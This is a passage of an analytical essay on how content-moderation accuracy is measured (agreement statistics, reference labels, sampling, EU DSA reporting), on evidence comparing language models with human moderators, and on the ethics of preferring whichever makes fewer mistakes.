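All the counts so far depend on knowing the right answer. In practice, the auditor uses a reference label, which is somebody's judgement about the post that the auditor treats as correct. The label is easy to establish for file matching, but it is an opinion where the standards are fuzzy, in Moor's sense. For the Bluesky sample, two researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

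Researchers usually report how often the labellers agreed, but the raw percentage can mislead when most posts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 27, but only 12 of those are the same posts. They disagree about 30 posts and agree about 970, so their agreement is 97%. Yet two people who each flagged 27 posts at random would agree about 94.7% of the time, because both would leave nearly everything alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

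kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement corrected for chance is (0.970 − 0.947) ÷ (1 − 0.947), or about 0.43. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts reached 0.81, which is high for this kind of work. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum, who disagreed about 29% of the removed posts and scored 0.46 on a related statistic. Even researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached only 0.38 on another such measure, according to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023).

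High agreement doesn't make the labels correct. If a trainer taught two reviewers the same misreading of a policy, they could have a kappa of 1 and still mislabel every post the misreading affects.

### Why the labellers always win

Suppose an auditor uses the labels of the human team from the example as the reference and tests a perfect moderator, which removes exactly the 27,000 real violations. The team had marked 26,465 posts as violations and was right about 21,600 of them. The auditor would therefore count 5,400 wrongful removals and 4,865 missed violations against the perfect moderator. Its precision would be measured at 80% and its sensitivity at about 82%, while the team would score 100% on both.

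A test that scores a machine by its agreement with human labels counts an error whenever the machine is right and the labellers are wrong. To get a perfect score, the machine must reproduce every label, including the mistaken ones. Such a score therefore can't show that the machine is better than the people who made the labels, even if it is.

A test can still show that a machine is better than people other than those who labeled it. A platform could have a panel spend ten minutes on each post, then compare the panel's labels with the machine's decisions and with those of reviewers who had fifteen seconds. Researchers can also measure whether a machine disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. For rudeness, Chou and colleagues found that language models matched Bluesky's own moderation decisions 84–91% of the time, while the human moderators they compared matched one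 another 83–92% of the time. This is decent evidence that the models judge rudeness about as people do, but it doesn't show which is right when a model and a person disagree.

### Experts and appeals

An obvious remedy is to get better labels. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, reports that platforms typically calculate precision by having experts re-examine a random sample of enforcement decisions. Experts have more time than ordinary reviewers and know the policy better. But, as the paper points out, they share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking. If the experts and the software misread a rule in the same way, the audit will miss the error. People from outside the company might notice it, though they would probably make more mistakes about the finer details of the policy.

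Appeals add the perspective of the user whose post was removed. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute gives an example in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million, and successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests wrongful removals increased too. But Davy explains that nobody can calculate Meta's precision from these figures, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and some groups appeal much more readily than others.

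Agarwal and colleagues propose using successful appeals to estimate a minimum error rate instead. If a platform reverses 47,000 out of a million removals, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however many other users didn't appeal. If the platform had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it would have broken that promise. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken or happened for an unrelated reason, such as new evidence or a change of policy.

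The minimum can be far below the true error rate. The human team in the worked example made 26,465 removals, of which about 18% were wrong. If 1,000 users appealed successfully, the appeals would establish only that at least 3.8% were wrong. A low number of reversals is therefore not evidence of good moderation, and a platform can reduce the number by rejecting more appeals. The reviewers who hear appeals may also misread a post in the same way as the moderator who removed it. Appeals against removals also don't measure missed violations. For those, the paper derives a similar minimum from posts that a platform left up and then removed after a user reported them.

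### Asking the same person twice

Another remedy is to collect several labels for each post and take the majority label. If one of five reviewers clicks the wrong button, the other four outvote her. But the vote also overrides a reviewer who read the post carefully and disagrees with the others, and the final label shows neither the mistake nor the disagreement.

In 2021 Gordon and colleagues tried to separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency within a single rater. They used a public collection of 1.8 million comments. Between four and ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not, and some had rated the same comment more than once. On comments where 55–60% of raters agreed, people contradicted their own earlier answer about 29% of the time. If someone departs from her usual answer with probability p, two of her answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so 29% implies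 that p is about 18%.

With this figure the researchers could estimate how many labels reflected a stable opinion. For a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic, they estimated that 54% of the labels came from people who really thought it toxic, 28% from people who really thought it harmless, and 18% from slips or moments of indecision. They discarded the last group and compared the classifier's single verdict with each person's stable opinion, whereas earlier tests had compared it with the majority vote.

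The adjustment sharply lowered measured performance, which was scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1.0. A popular type of classifier dropped from 0.97 to 0.73. Even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority vote correctly would have reached only 0.73, with a precision of 77% and a sensitivity of 49%. On a task where people mostly agree, identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a perfect classifier still had 99.7% accuracy after the same adjustment.

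The ceiling comes from disagreement among the raters, so it applies to any moderator, human or machine, that gives one verdict per comment. The result is therefore not evidence that people moderate better than machines. The raters were judging toxicity in general, whereas reviewers apply a written policy, which may settle some disputes. How many it settles is unclear, since in a study the researchers cite, giving people a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. The researchers' method also gives a classifier no credit for a verdict that an undecided rater would have accepted.

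Kumar, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who identified as LGBTQ+, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic. Respondents disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments. If the majority decides each label, it may therefore tend to outvote the people most at risk of harassment. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed that developers explicitly choose whose judgements a model should follow, as if selecting a jury. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a model that learns to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much people will disagree about it, which could help a platform decide which comments need human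 review.

None of these methods can determine whose opinion ought to count. A volunteer forum might reasonably follow its own members, but a platform with users in a hundred countries has no such obvious group to follow. Whoever selects the labellers partly decides what the platform's rules mean.

### Which posts to check

Precision is fairly easy to measure. People label a random sample of the posts that the moderator removed, and the share that broke a rule is the precision. But that sample can't be used to measure sensitivity, because it contains no missed violations. Including posts that users have reported helps only a little, since it adds only violations that somebody noticed and reported. For example, members of a private group who all enjoy the abuse in it are unlikely to report it.

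The choice of sample can greatly change a moderator's apparent performance. Majumdar and colleagues reported that Bluesky's moderation system had a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 12% on random posts, but a precision of 83% and a sensitivity of 100% on posts it had already labelled. The sensitivity on the second sample had to be 100%, because that sample left out everything the system had missed. The figures for random posts are rough, since only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke a rule.

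To estimate sensitivity properly, people have to search the posts left up for violations, which may be rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels this takes. Let p be the share of these posts that break a rule. To estimate p to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, people must label roughly 96 × (1 − p) ÷ p randomly chosen posts. That is about 9,500 posts if p is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

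In the worked example, checking the human team this way would take about 17,000 labels and checking the machine about 34,000. More labels are needed to check a moderator that catches a larger share of violations. Commercial moderators in India described reviewing 1,500 items a shift. At that pace, 34,000 labels would take one person about 23 shifts, and an audit should go more slowly.

Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which requires less labelling. A classifier first sorts the posts into groups by how likely they are to break a rule. People then label a random sample from each group, taking more from the groups where the labels vary most, and weight each group's result by its size. The classifier only does the sorting, so a poor one makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result. In a simulation with 1.7 million comments, the best version cut labelling by up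 to half.

They also tried the method on six Reddit forums, where they looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up. They estimated that moderators had removed at most about 10% of the attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and had to assume that every removal was correct.

### What "accuracy" means in Europe

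The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) made sampling and reference labels a legal matter by obliging platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. The Act doesn't define accuracy. Taken literally, it is the share of all decisions that are correct, which is a nearly useless measure when violations are rare. In the worked example, the human team would score 99.0% and the machine 98.8%, but a moderator that never removed anything would score 97.3%.

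Wei and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a crude filter that deleted any comment containing one of ten words. It was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it deleted were not toxic. They proposed reading "accuracy" in the Act as precision and recall, reported separately, partly for legal reasons. Wrongly removing a comment interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while missing hate speech fails to protect someone from discrimination. EU law requires a balance between these rights, and precision and recall together show roughly how a platform has balanced them. A single combined score would not show whether the platform removes too much or too little.

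The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) calls for platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately, along with how they calculated them. It does not specify who should supply the reference labels or which posts to sample. A platform could get very different recall figures depending on whether it measures recall over everything visible on the service or only over posts that users have reported.

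The first reports in the new format covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. For content posted by users, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke a rule, and the software missed nearly all of the posts that did. Software that did nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. YouTube may also have defined recall in some unusual way.

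Agarwal and colleagues note that the rules still allow platforms to base their accuracy figure on complaints, counting a decision as correct unless someone successfully challenged it. This takes almost no extra work, because the platform already has the records. But a platform could then raise its published accuracy by rejecting more complaints.

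## Do machines make fewer mistakes than human moderators?

Platforms publish accuracy figures under EU law, but with too little detail about their methods to show whether machines make fewer mistakes than human moderators. Tests in which people and programs judge the same posts provide better evidence, but researchers have run only a few, mostly on short posts in English. Machines did better on some kinds of content and people on others. Nobody has published a fair comparison for much of what platforms moderate.

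### Rudeness, intolerance and threats

In February 2026 Chou and colleagues tested seven language models on posts from Bluesky. Four were commercial: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The other three, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron Nano 9B, were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and each fits on one consumer graphics card. Companies have since released newer models, so machines may perform better today than they did in this test.

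The researchers used 3,306 English-language posts that had no pictures and were not replies. To test for rudeness, they took 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random unlabelled posts. They inferred that people had applied the labels, because more than 80% arrived at least a day after the post. Two of the researchers then judged every post against Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, and each model answered yes or no using the same definition.

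For rudeness, the models matched Bluesky's decisions about as often (84–91%) as the human judges, Bluesky's moderators and the two researchers, matched one another (83–92%). On posts about which all the humans agreed, the models caught 95–98% of the rude ones but also flagged 4–9% of the harmless ones. For threats and intolerance, they almost never flagged a harmless post, but all except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b missed substantially more violations. The researchers attribute this difference to how Bluesky defines the categories. Its definition of rudeness includes crude language and disrespectful comments, which are easy to find in a text. It defines intolerance only as "Discrimination against protected groups", so the model has to infer which groups are protected and what counts as discrimination.

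Two features of the test probably make the models look better than they are. First, it excluded the posts on which the humans disagreed, which were the hardest ones. Second, the researchers reached GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 through a Microsoft service that blocks text it classifies as harmful, and they counted each blocked post as a "yes" from the model. In the threat test, the service blocked between 255 and 324 posts for each of the three models, so Microsoft's filter may have caught many of the threats credited to them.

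A model that judges single posts as well as a person does may still be a poor choice for searching a whole platform, because more of its flags will be wrong if rude posts are rarer there than in the test, where 40% of posts carried a "rude" label. Suppose 1% of posts are rude. Out of a million posts, a model with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 96%, the best figures in the study, would flag 9,800 rude posts and 39,600 harmless ones, so about four out of five flagged posts would be harmless. Bluesky's moderators had labelled only 26 of about 4.3 million comparable posts as rude, so they almost certainly weren't reading every post.

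### Searching every post

Majumdar and colleagues tested this harder task in September 2026. They gave several models Bluesky's full policy and had them judge the 1,000 random posts, including any pictures. They then compared the results with how Bluesky's own system had handled the same posts. The table converts the precision and sensitivity figures into approximate numbers of posts, assuming that 27 of the 1,000 were violations.

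| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted posts flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 18 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 11 | 35 | 46 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The researchers emphasise that Gemini's F1 score was nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, 0.60 against 0.22. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity and is low whenever either is low, so Bluesky's system scored badly because it missed so many violations. However, Gemini made about as many mistakes as Bluesky's system, and GPT-5.6 made nearly twice as many. Gemini caught 15 more violations than Bluesky's system but also flagged 15 more permitted posts, so it is the better moderator only if a missed violation is worse than a wrongful removal. The sample contained so few violations that a handful of posts could change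 which system looks better.

Bluesky's system is partly automated, and probably no person had looked at most of the random posts, so this also did not compare machines with people. The gap was much smaller on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, where its precision was 83%, compared with 87–88% for the four best models.

A further sample contained 1,000 unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones. The researchers judged that about 35% of them broke the rules. Gemini caught 87% of those violations with a precision of 80%. The models' main advantage over Bluesky's system seems to be that they can examine posts that nobody has time to read.

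Accuracy also varies between models. None of the models in the table flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news organisations, universities and similar accounts. But Llama Guard 4, a smaller model that Meta built to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged about 15% of them when it applied its own rules. On the random posts, its precision was 9%. A platform that chose Llama Guard 4 because it was sold as a safety model would have got much worse moderation than one that pasted its policy into the prompt of an ordinary language model.

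### Videos and older models

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work for Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos, so they looked for content an advertiser might want to avoid, such as alcohol, military conflict or videos for children. Much of this content broke no platform rule. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, three smaller or older versions of these two, and Llama 3.2 Vision. The researchers gave each model key frames, the transcript and the title of each video, and asked it questions such as whether the video featured alcohol. A fixed formula then combined the answers into a verdict.

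The human reviewers were more accurate than every model, though they cost many times more. But they had better working conditions than most moderators. They watched up to a minute of each video, while commercial moderators in India described spending 15 to 20 seconds on an item. They also supplied the labels, and a senior member of the same team measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their work. The result is good evidence that careful professionals could beat the models of early 2025 at this task, but it is little evidence about hurried reviewers or current models. More than half of the videos contained something an advertiser might avoid, so we also cannot infer much from the test about searching a whole platform.

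Results from a few years ago were clearly worse. According to Chou and colleagues, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 on comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The commercial models judged toxicity correctly 70–73% of the time, compared with 63% for Llama 2. In another study from the same period, GPT-3.5 caught only 43% of posts that broke Reddit communities' rules, although the researchers or GPT-3.5 itself had written three-quarters of those posts. The tasks differ too much to measure progress exactly, but platforms now have little reason to use these models, so the results are a poor argument against automated moderation today.

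### Meta's own tests

Outsiders can't inspect the comparison that affects the most people, between Meta's AI systems and its human reviewers. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes Meta as writing in May 2025 that it was beginning to see language models perform better than people "for select policy areas". In March 2026 Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years. In the most striking early result it reported, the systems caught twice as many adult sexual solicitation violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

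By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars, but Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the models were better.

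Meta supported this by saying that its language models made 13% fewer errors than humans and caught 10% more violations, The Decoder reported in June. In November Meta gave the Guardian the same figures and attributed them to its "latest tests". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces that statement. Either Meta was repeating its earlier results, or later tests produced identical ones.

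Neither statement gives the number of posts Meta tested, their languages, or what counted as a mistake. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) adds that nobody has independently verified the figures. Without these details, it is hard to know even how large the improvement is. Finding 10% more violations would mean catching 55 of every 100 if reviewers had been catching 50, but 88 if they had been catching 80.

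The other number is more ambiguous. Meta describes the 13% as fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which may refer only to wrongful removals or may include missed violations as well. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, and reviewers get 9% wrong, roughly the rate for Facebook as a whole, the models would get about 7.8% wrong, or 78 removals in every thousand instead of 90. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it is small enough that the models could make fewer mistakes overall and still be much worse than people at some tasks.

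Total mistakes could fall even if the models did worse in most languages. Suppose that 80% of the reviewers' mistakes concern English posts, and that the models make 20% fewer mistakes in English but 15% more in every other language. The total would still fall by 13%. The result for sexual solicitation also suggests that performance is uneven. If that area improved by more than 60% and the average improved by 13%, other areas must have improved much less, and some may have got worse.

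Meta says that before deployment it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model does better than ordinary reviewers. However, heise online reports that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the test may miss errors that the model and those experienced reviewers both make.

### What Meta's staff report

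Meta employees who spoke to the press describe a much worse system. Some told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, that the company was moving too fast, and that it had too few ways to measure performance. Meta rejects these claims. In November, staff told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. They said that the AI had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One said that it was now difficult to get a mistake corrected, even for a user who knew somebody at the company.

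These employees spoke anonymously, and some may fear for their own jobs. The individual failures they see can't establish an error rate, but they work close enough to the system to notice failures that an average would hide. Their account is also compatible with Meta's, because the models could make fewer mistakes overall while making more in the languages and types of case that these employees handle.

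Meta's regular reports offer a partial check. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates its precision from samples that people label. Social Media Today reported that precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. If the models had caused wrongful removals on a very large scale, precision should have fallen, and it didn't. But the figure combines the work of software and reviewers, so the models' own precision could still be lower.

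The nearest available figure for missed violations is Meta's estimate of how much prohibited material remains on its platforms. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits its language models. However, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it had begun using AI to help make these estimates and that its next reports would reflect the change. If similar models now both remove nudity and measure how much remains, they could fail to count the same nudity they failed to remove.

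Repro Uncensored, a group that collects reports of digital censorship, recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and at least 514 in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae. The increase could reflect more wrongful removals or more people knowing where to report them. Infobae also points out that the group's records don't prove that each decision was a mistake or that AI made it.

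### Inconsistent people

An error rate doesn't show how mistakes are spread among users. Human moderators' mistakes tend to be scattered, because two reviewers may treat the same post differently, and the same reviewer may treat it differently from one day to the next.

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, measured disagreement among moderators using five years of public logs from 24 Reddit forums. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on the same post or comment, for instance if one removed it and another put it back. About one case in seven was disputed. Most of the forums dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. On the other hand, the method misses any disagreement where no second moderator acted on the case.

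Inexperience explains some of these disputes. Human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had, on average, been in the role 51 days longer than the person they reversed. Other disputes probably reflect real uncertainty. Trolling and brigading, in which members of one community work together to disrupt another, were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones. Both depend on what the poster intended, which may not be clear from the text.

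Changes in training can also shift how a whole team of reviewers labels content. At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company believes much of the apparent increase arose because reviewers labelled samples differently after it changed how it trained them and organised their work. Fatigue presumably also makes people who review 1,500 items a shift less consistent, although none of these studies measured it.

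### Repeated and arbitrary machine mistakes

A program is more likely than human moderators to repeat the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 women each quote a slur to condemn it, which the rules allow. If human reviewers wrongly remove such posts 20% of the time, they take down about 200. If all 200 women appeal and other reviewers with the same error rate decide the appeals independently, about 40 posts stay down. A model that applies the exception correctly may leave all 1,000 posts up. But if it misapplies the exception, it may remove them all, and it will probably do so again if the platform uses the same model to decide appeals.

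Software and badly trained teams of reviewers can both make the same error thousands of times, but software makes such errors easier to produce. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A human workforce could hardly become that much worse overnight and then recover.

The Reddit logs contain an older example, since Alipour and colleagues used only decisions made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the forums' bots often worked from simple rules such as lists of forbidden words. In disputed cases where a bot acted first, about 95% of its actions were removals. When a bot acted first and a person had the last word, the usual sequence was a removal by the bot followed directly by a person's approval. These bots were much cruder than language models, so the high rate of reversals is not evidence against current systems.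 People also left most of the bots' actions in place, since at most about 14% of the nearly 1.9 million in the logs belonged to disputed cases, though perhaps nobody checked many of the others.

Two language models can be equally accurate overall but make different decisions about the same post. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had matching F1 scores both on random posts and on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Yet Qwen classified as safe some posts that Gemma classified as rude. When the researchers asked both models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on these posts, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions to it.

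Human review didn't settle which model was right. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the disagreements and chose the better decision in each, with the option of accepting both or neither. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27. For the posts that one model called rude and the other safe, the two researchers chose the same answer 40% of the time. Each model's decisions in these cases therefore followed a defensible reading of the policy fairly consistently, and were not simply random errors.

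The outcome for a user can still be arbitrary, because whether her post stays up may depend on which company's model the platform is using at the time. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff around June 2026 to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch could change the decision on many borderline posts even if the policy and the average accuracy stayed the same. Human review is arbitrary in a similar way, since the decision may depend on which reviewer receives the post. But one reviewer's tendencies affect only the posts she sees, while a model's tendencies affect every post of a given kind until the company replaces the model.

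### Languages and dialects

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It gave no error rates by language, so the claim can't be compared with its staff's complaints. The independent tests don't make up for the missing data. Chou and colleagues used only English posts. About two-thirds of the videos in Zefr's study were in other languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Japanese, but the study concerned advertising and used models that are now old.

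*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) provides better evidence on hate speech. It tested open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective API (a commercial service that scores text for toxicity) and GPT-5.1 on Twitter posts in several languages. In every language, relying on the software alone would have meant either removing large amounts of harmless content or leaving up a substantial share of the hate speech.

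The researchers then simulated a system in which software selects posts for human reviewers, and estimated how much of users' engagement with hateful posts it would prevent. With the numbers of reviewers that platforms reported, the system prevented only 24.5% of this engagement on average across six languages. About 1,000 reviewers were enough for a large reduction in German, but a comparable reduction in Arabic required at least ten times as many. Weaker software, more posts to check, or both could explain the difference, but in any case Arabic speakers would get worse moderation from a team of the same size.

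A much-quoted statistic is that Facebook's algorithms wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. It comes from internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, and it concerned software for detecting terrorist content. The figure makes sense only as a share of what the software removed, meaning that about 77 of every 100 posts it removed as terrorist content were removed wrongly. It can't be a share of all harmless Arabic posts, because Facebook plainly didn't delete three-quarters of those. The software, a single classifier from around 2020, therefore had a very poor precision of 23%. The figure doesn't measure how often Arabic speakers in general lose their posts, and it doesn't apply to the language models that Meta uses now.

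Dialects within a language can cause similar trouble. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came from the human labels. People were less likely to label a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Replacing such a classifier with the people who labelled its training data would therefore have kept much of the bias.

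Human review can also be weak in smaller languages, because a platform may employ nobody who reads them and so can review posts only through translation. A mediocre model might be an improvement there and still be much worse than the moderation that English speakers get.

### Which decisions each makes better

Machines are so much better than human moderators at finding copies of known illegal files that a formal test would add little, since no reviewer could compare every upload with a list of millions of hashes. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026, and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes material that neither Meta nor its users found and doesn't measure how many removals were wrong, so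 it is not an accuracy rate, though it is often mistaken for one.

Machines probably also do better against scams, spam and impersonation, because the evidence is often spread across many small signs. Meta describes an account takeover that its AI recognised from a login at a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these on its own would look harmless to a reviewer. Meta also says that one system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Meta is the only source for these results, but it is plausible that software would have the advantage here.

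A good model may be less accurate than a careful professional, but more accurate than a hurried one, at identifying nudity, drugs and other things plainly visible in a picture or video. Zefr's reviewers did better than the models of early 2025, while Meta's systems reportedly did much better than its review teams at finding sexual solicitation. Since most commercial reviewers are hurried, a platform that switched to a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with this material. Medical, artistic and news images are likely to be exceptions.

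Neither machines nor human moderators clearly make fewer mistakes when judging rude posts in English. Models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and when they disagree, no further fact about rudeness would show which of them is right.

People are still better than models at judging threats, harassment and hate speech, as long as they can see the conversation and have time to read it. Most of the models that Chou and colleagues tested missed more threats than rude posts. Neither Bluesky study gave the models the surrounding thread, so nobody has yet shown that a model can use it as well as a moderator who knows the people involved. However, platforms don't employ enough such moderators to read everything, and a model that catches some threats is better than no review.

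Human moderators have their strongest advantage in the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues studied. Language models matched the moderators' final decisions less often in these cases than in undisputed ones, and were worse at identifying posts the moderators would approve than posts they would remove. The test treated the moderators' final decisions as correct, so it could not have shown that a model was more accurate than the moderators. But in a community that makes its own rules, the considered decision of its experienced moderators is about as close to a right answer as anyone can get.

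## Should whoever makes fewer mistakes make the decisions?

Suppose a platform has shown that a program makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers at recognising nudity. Many people would conclude that the program should do the job. Set out in full, this argument from accuracy runs as follows:

1. Moderation mistakes harm people. A wrongful removal can cost someone an audience or an income, and a missed threat can leave its target in danger.
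2. For some kinds of decision, one of the methods open to the platform does less harm through its mistakes than the others.
3. It is wrong to choose a method that does more harm unless something else about that method makes up for it.
4. Nothing else about the more harmful methods makes up for it.
5. Therefore the platform should use the method that does less harm.

The argument depends on comparing amounts of harm, so a platform can use it only after deciding how much worse a missed threat is than a wrongly deleted joke. It supports using human moderators wherever they do less harm than software. Most critics accept that mistakes matter but think other things matter too.

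### Formulas against experts

Some of the support for the argument comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, someone puts the information into a formula, such as one that adds a fixed number of points for each previous conviction. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, and in all but one the formula was at least as accurate as the expert.

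By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared experts with mechanical methods on a wide range of predictions. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis combining their results, found the mechanical method modestly more accurate, by about 10% on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in only 6–16%. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded from this evidence that using the less accurate method on matters that affect people is unethical as well as irrational.

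The evidence only partly applies to content moderation. Researchers can find out whether a prisoner reoffended as predicted without asking another expert, but nothing that happens later shows whether a sarcastic post broke a rule. The research also mostly concerns how people and formulas combine information, but a volunteer moderator often has information that a program lacks, such as how two members usually talk to each other. People seem to be better at gathering information than at combining it. If that holds for moderation, decisions might be better if a person found out the context and a program weighed it. Platforms often do the reverse, using software to summarise the evidence for a reviewer, who then decides.

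Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain much of the weakness of expert judgement by its inconsistency. In *Noise* (2021), they describe an insurance company whose underwriters independently set prices for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The authors call such unwanted variation noise, and distinguish it from bias, which is the average error. The two combine in a standard formula:

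mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose reviewers score posts for severity from 0 to 100, and the platform removes anything above 70. The reviewers' scores are 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so their mean squared error is 25 + 400 = 425. A program's scores are always exactly 15 points too high, so its mean squared error is 225. The program has three times the bias but a smaller overall error. However, it would wrongly remove every post whose correct score is between 55 and 70, while the reviewers would remove only some of them.

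Language models have biases of this kind. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang in which some older models labelled too few posts as abusive, while others, whose developers had used human feedback to make them cautious, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

Consistency may also matter apart from accuracy. Kashyap and Formosa (2023), in *The Authority to Moderate*, argue that owning a platform gives a company limited authority to moderate it. One limit is procedural injustice, which arises when a company applies its guidelines arbitrarily. If two people post the same picture and only one loses it, that person has a complaint even if the company could have defended removing both. A program that treated both people alike would have some moral advantage over inconsistent reviewers, even if it made as many mistakes.

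### Why missed violations are the platform's business

The philosopher Jeffrey Howard (2024) argues in *The Ethics of Social Media* that platforms have a moral duty to moderate, even if the harm in a case such as a threat is the doing of the user who makes it and not of the platform.

He starts from the duty to rescue. Anyone who can save a drowning child without undue burden ought to do so, and a platform that learns of a dangerous post can remove it without undue burden. But the duty to rescue doesn't require people to hire lifeguards, so it would require a platform to act only on posts it becomes aware of.

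A stronger duty comes from complicity. If a parking garage company refuses to install proper lighting, it shares responsibility for crimes it could have foreseen and made less likely. Similarly, Howard argues, a platform that provides a space where people will foreseeably incite violence must look for such posts and not just wait for reports. It has a still stronger duty not to recommend them to a larger audience. A platform could avoid all complicity only by closing, and the public would lose too much if it did, so it only has to take reasonable steps.

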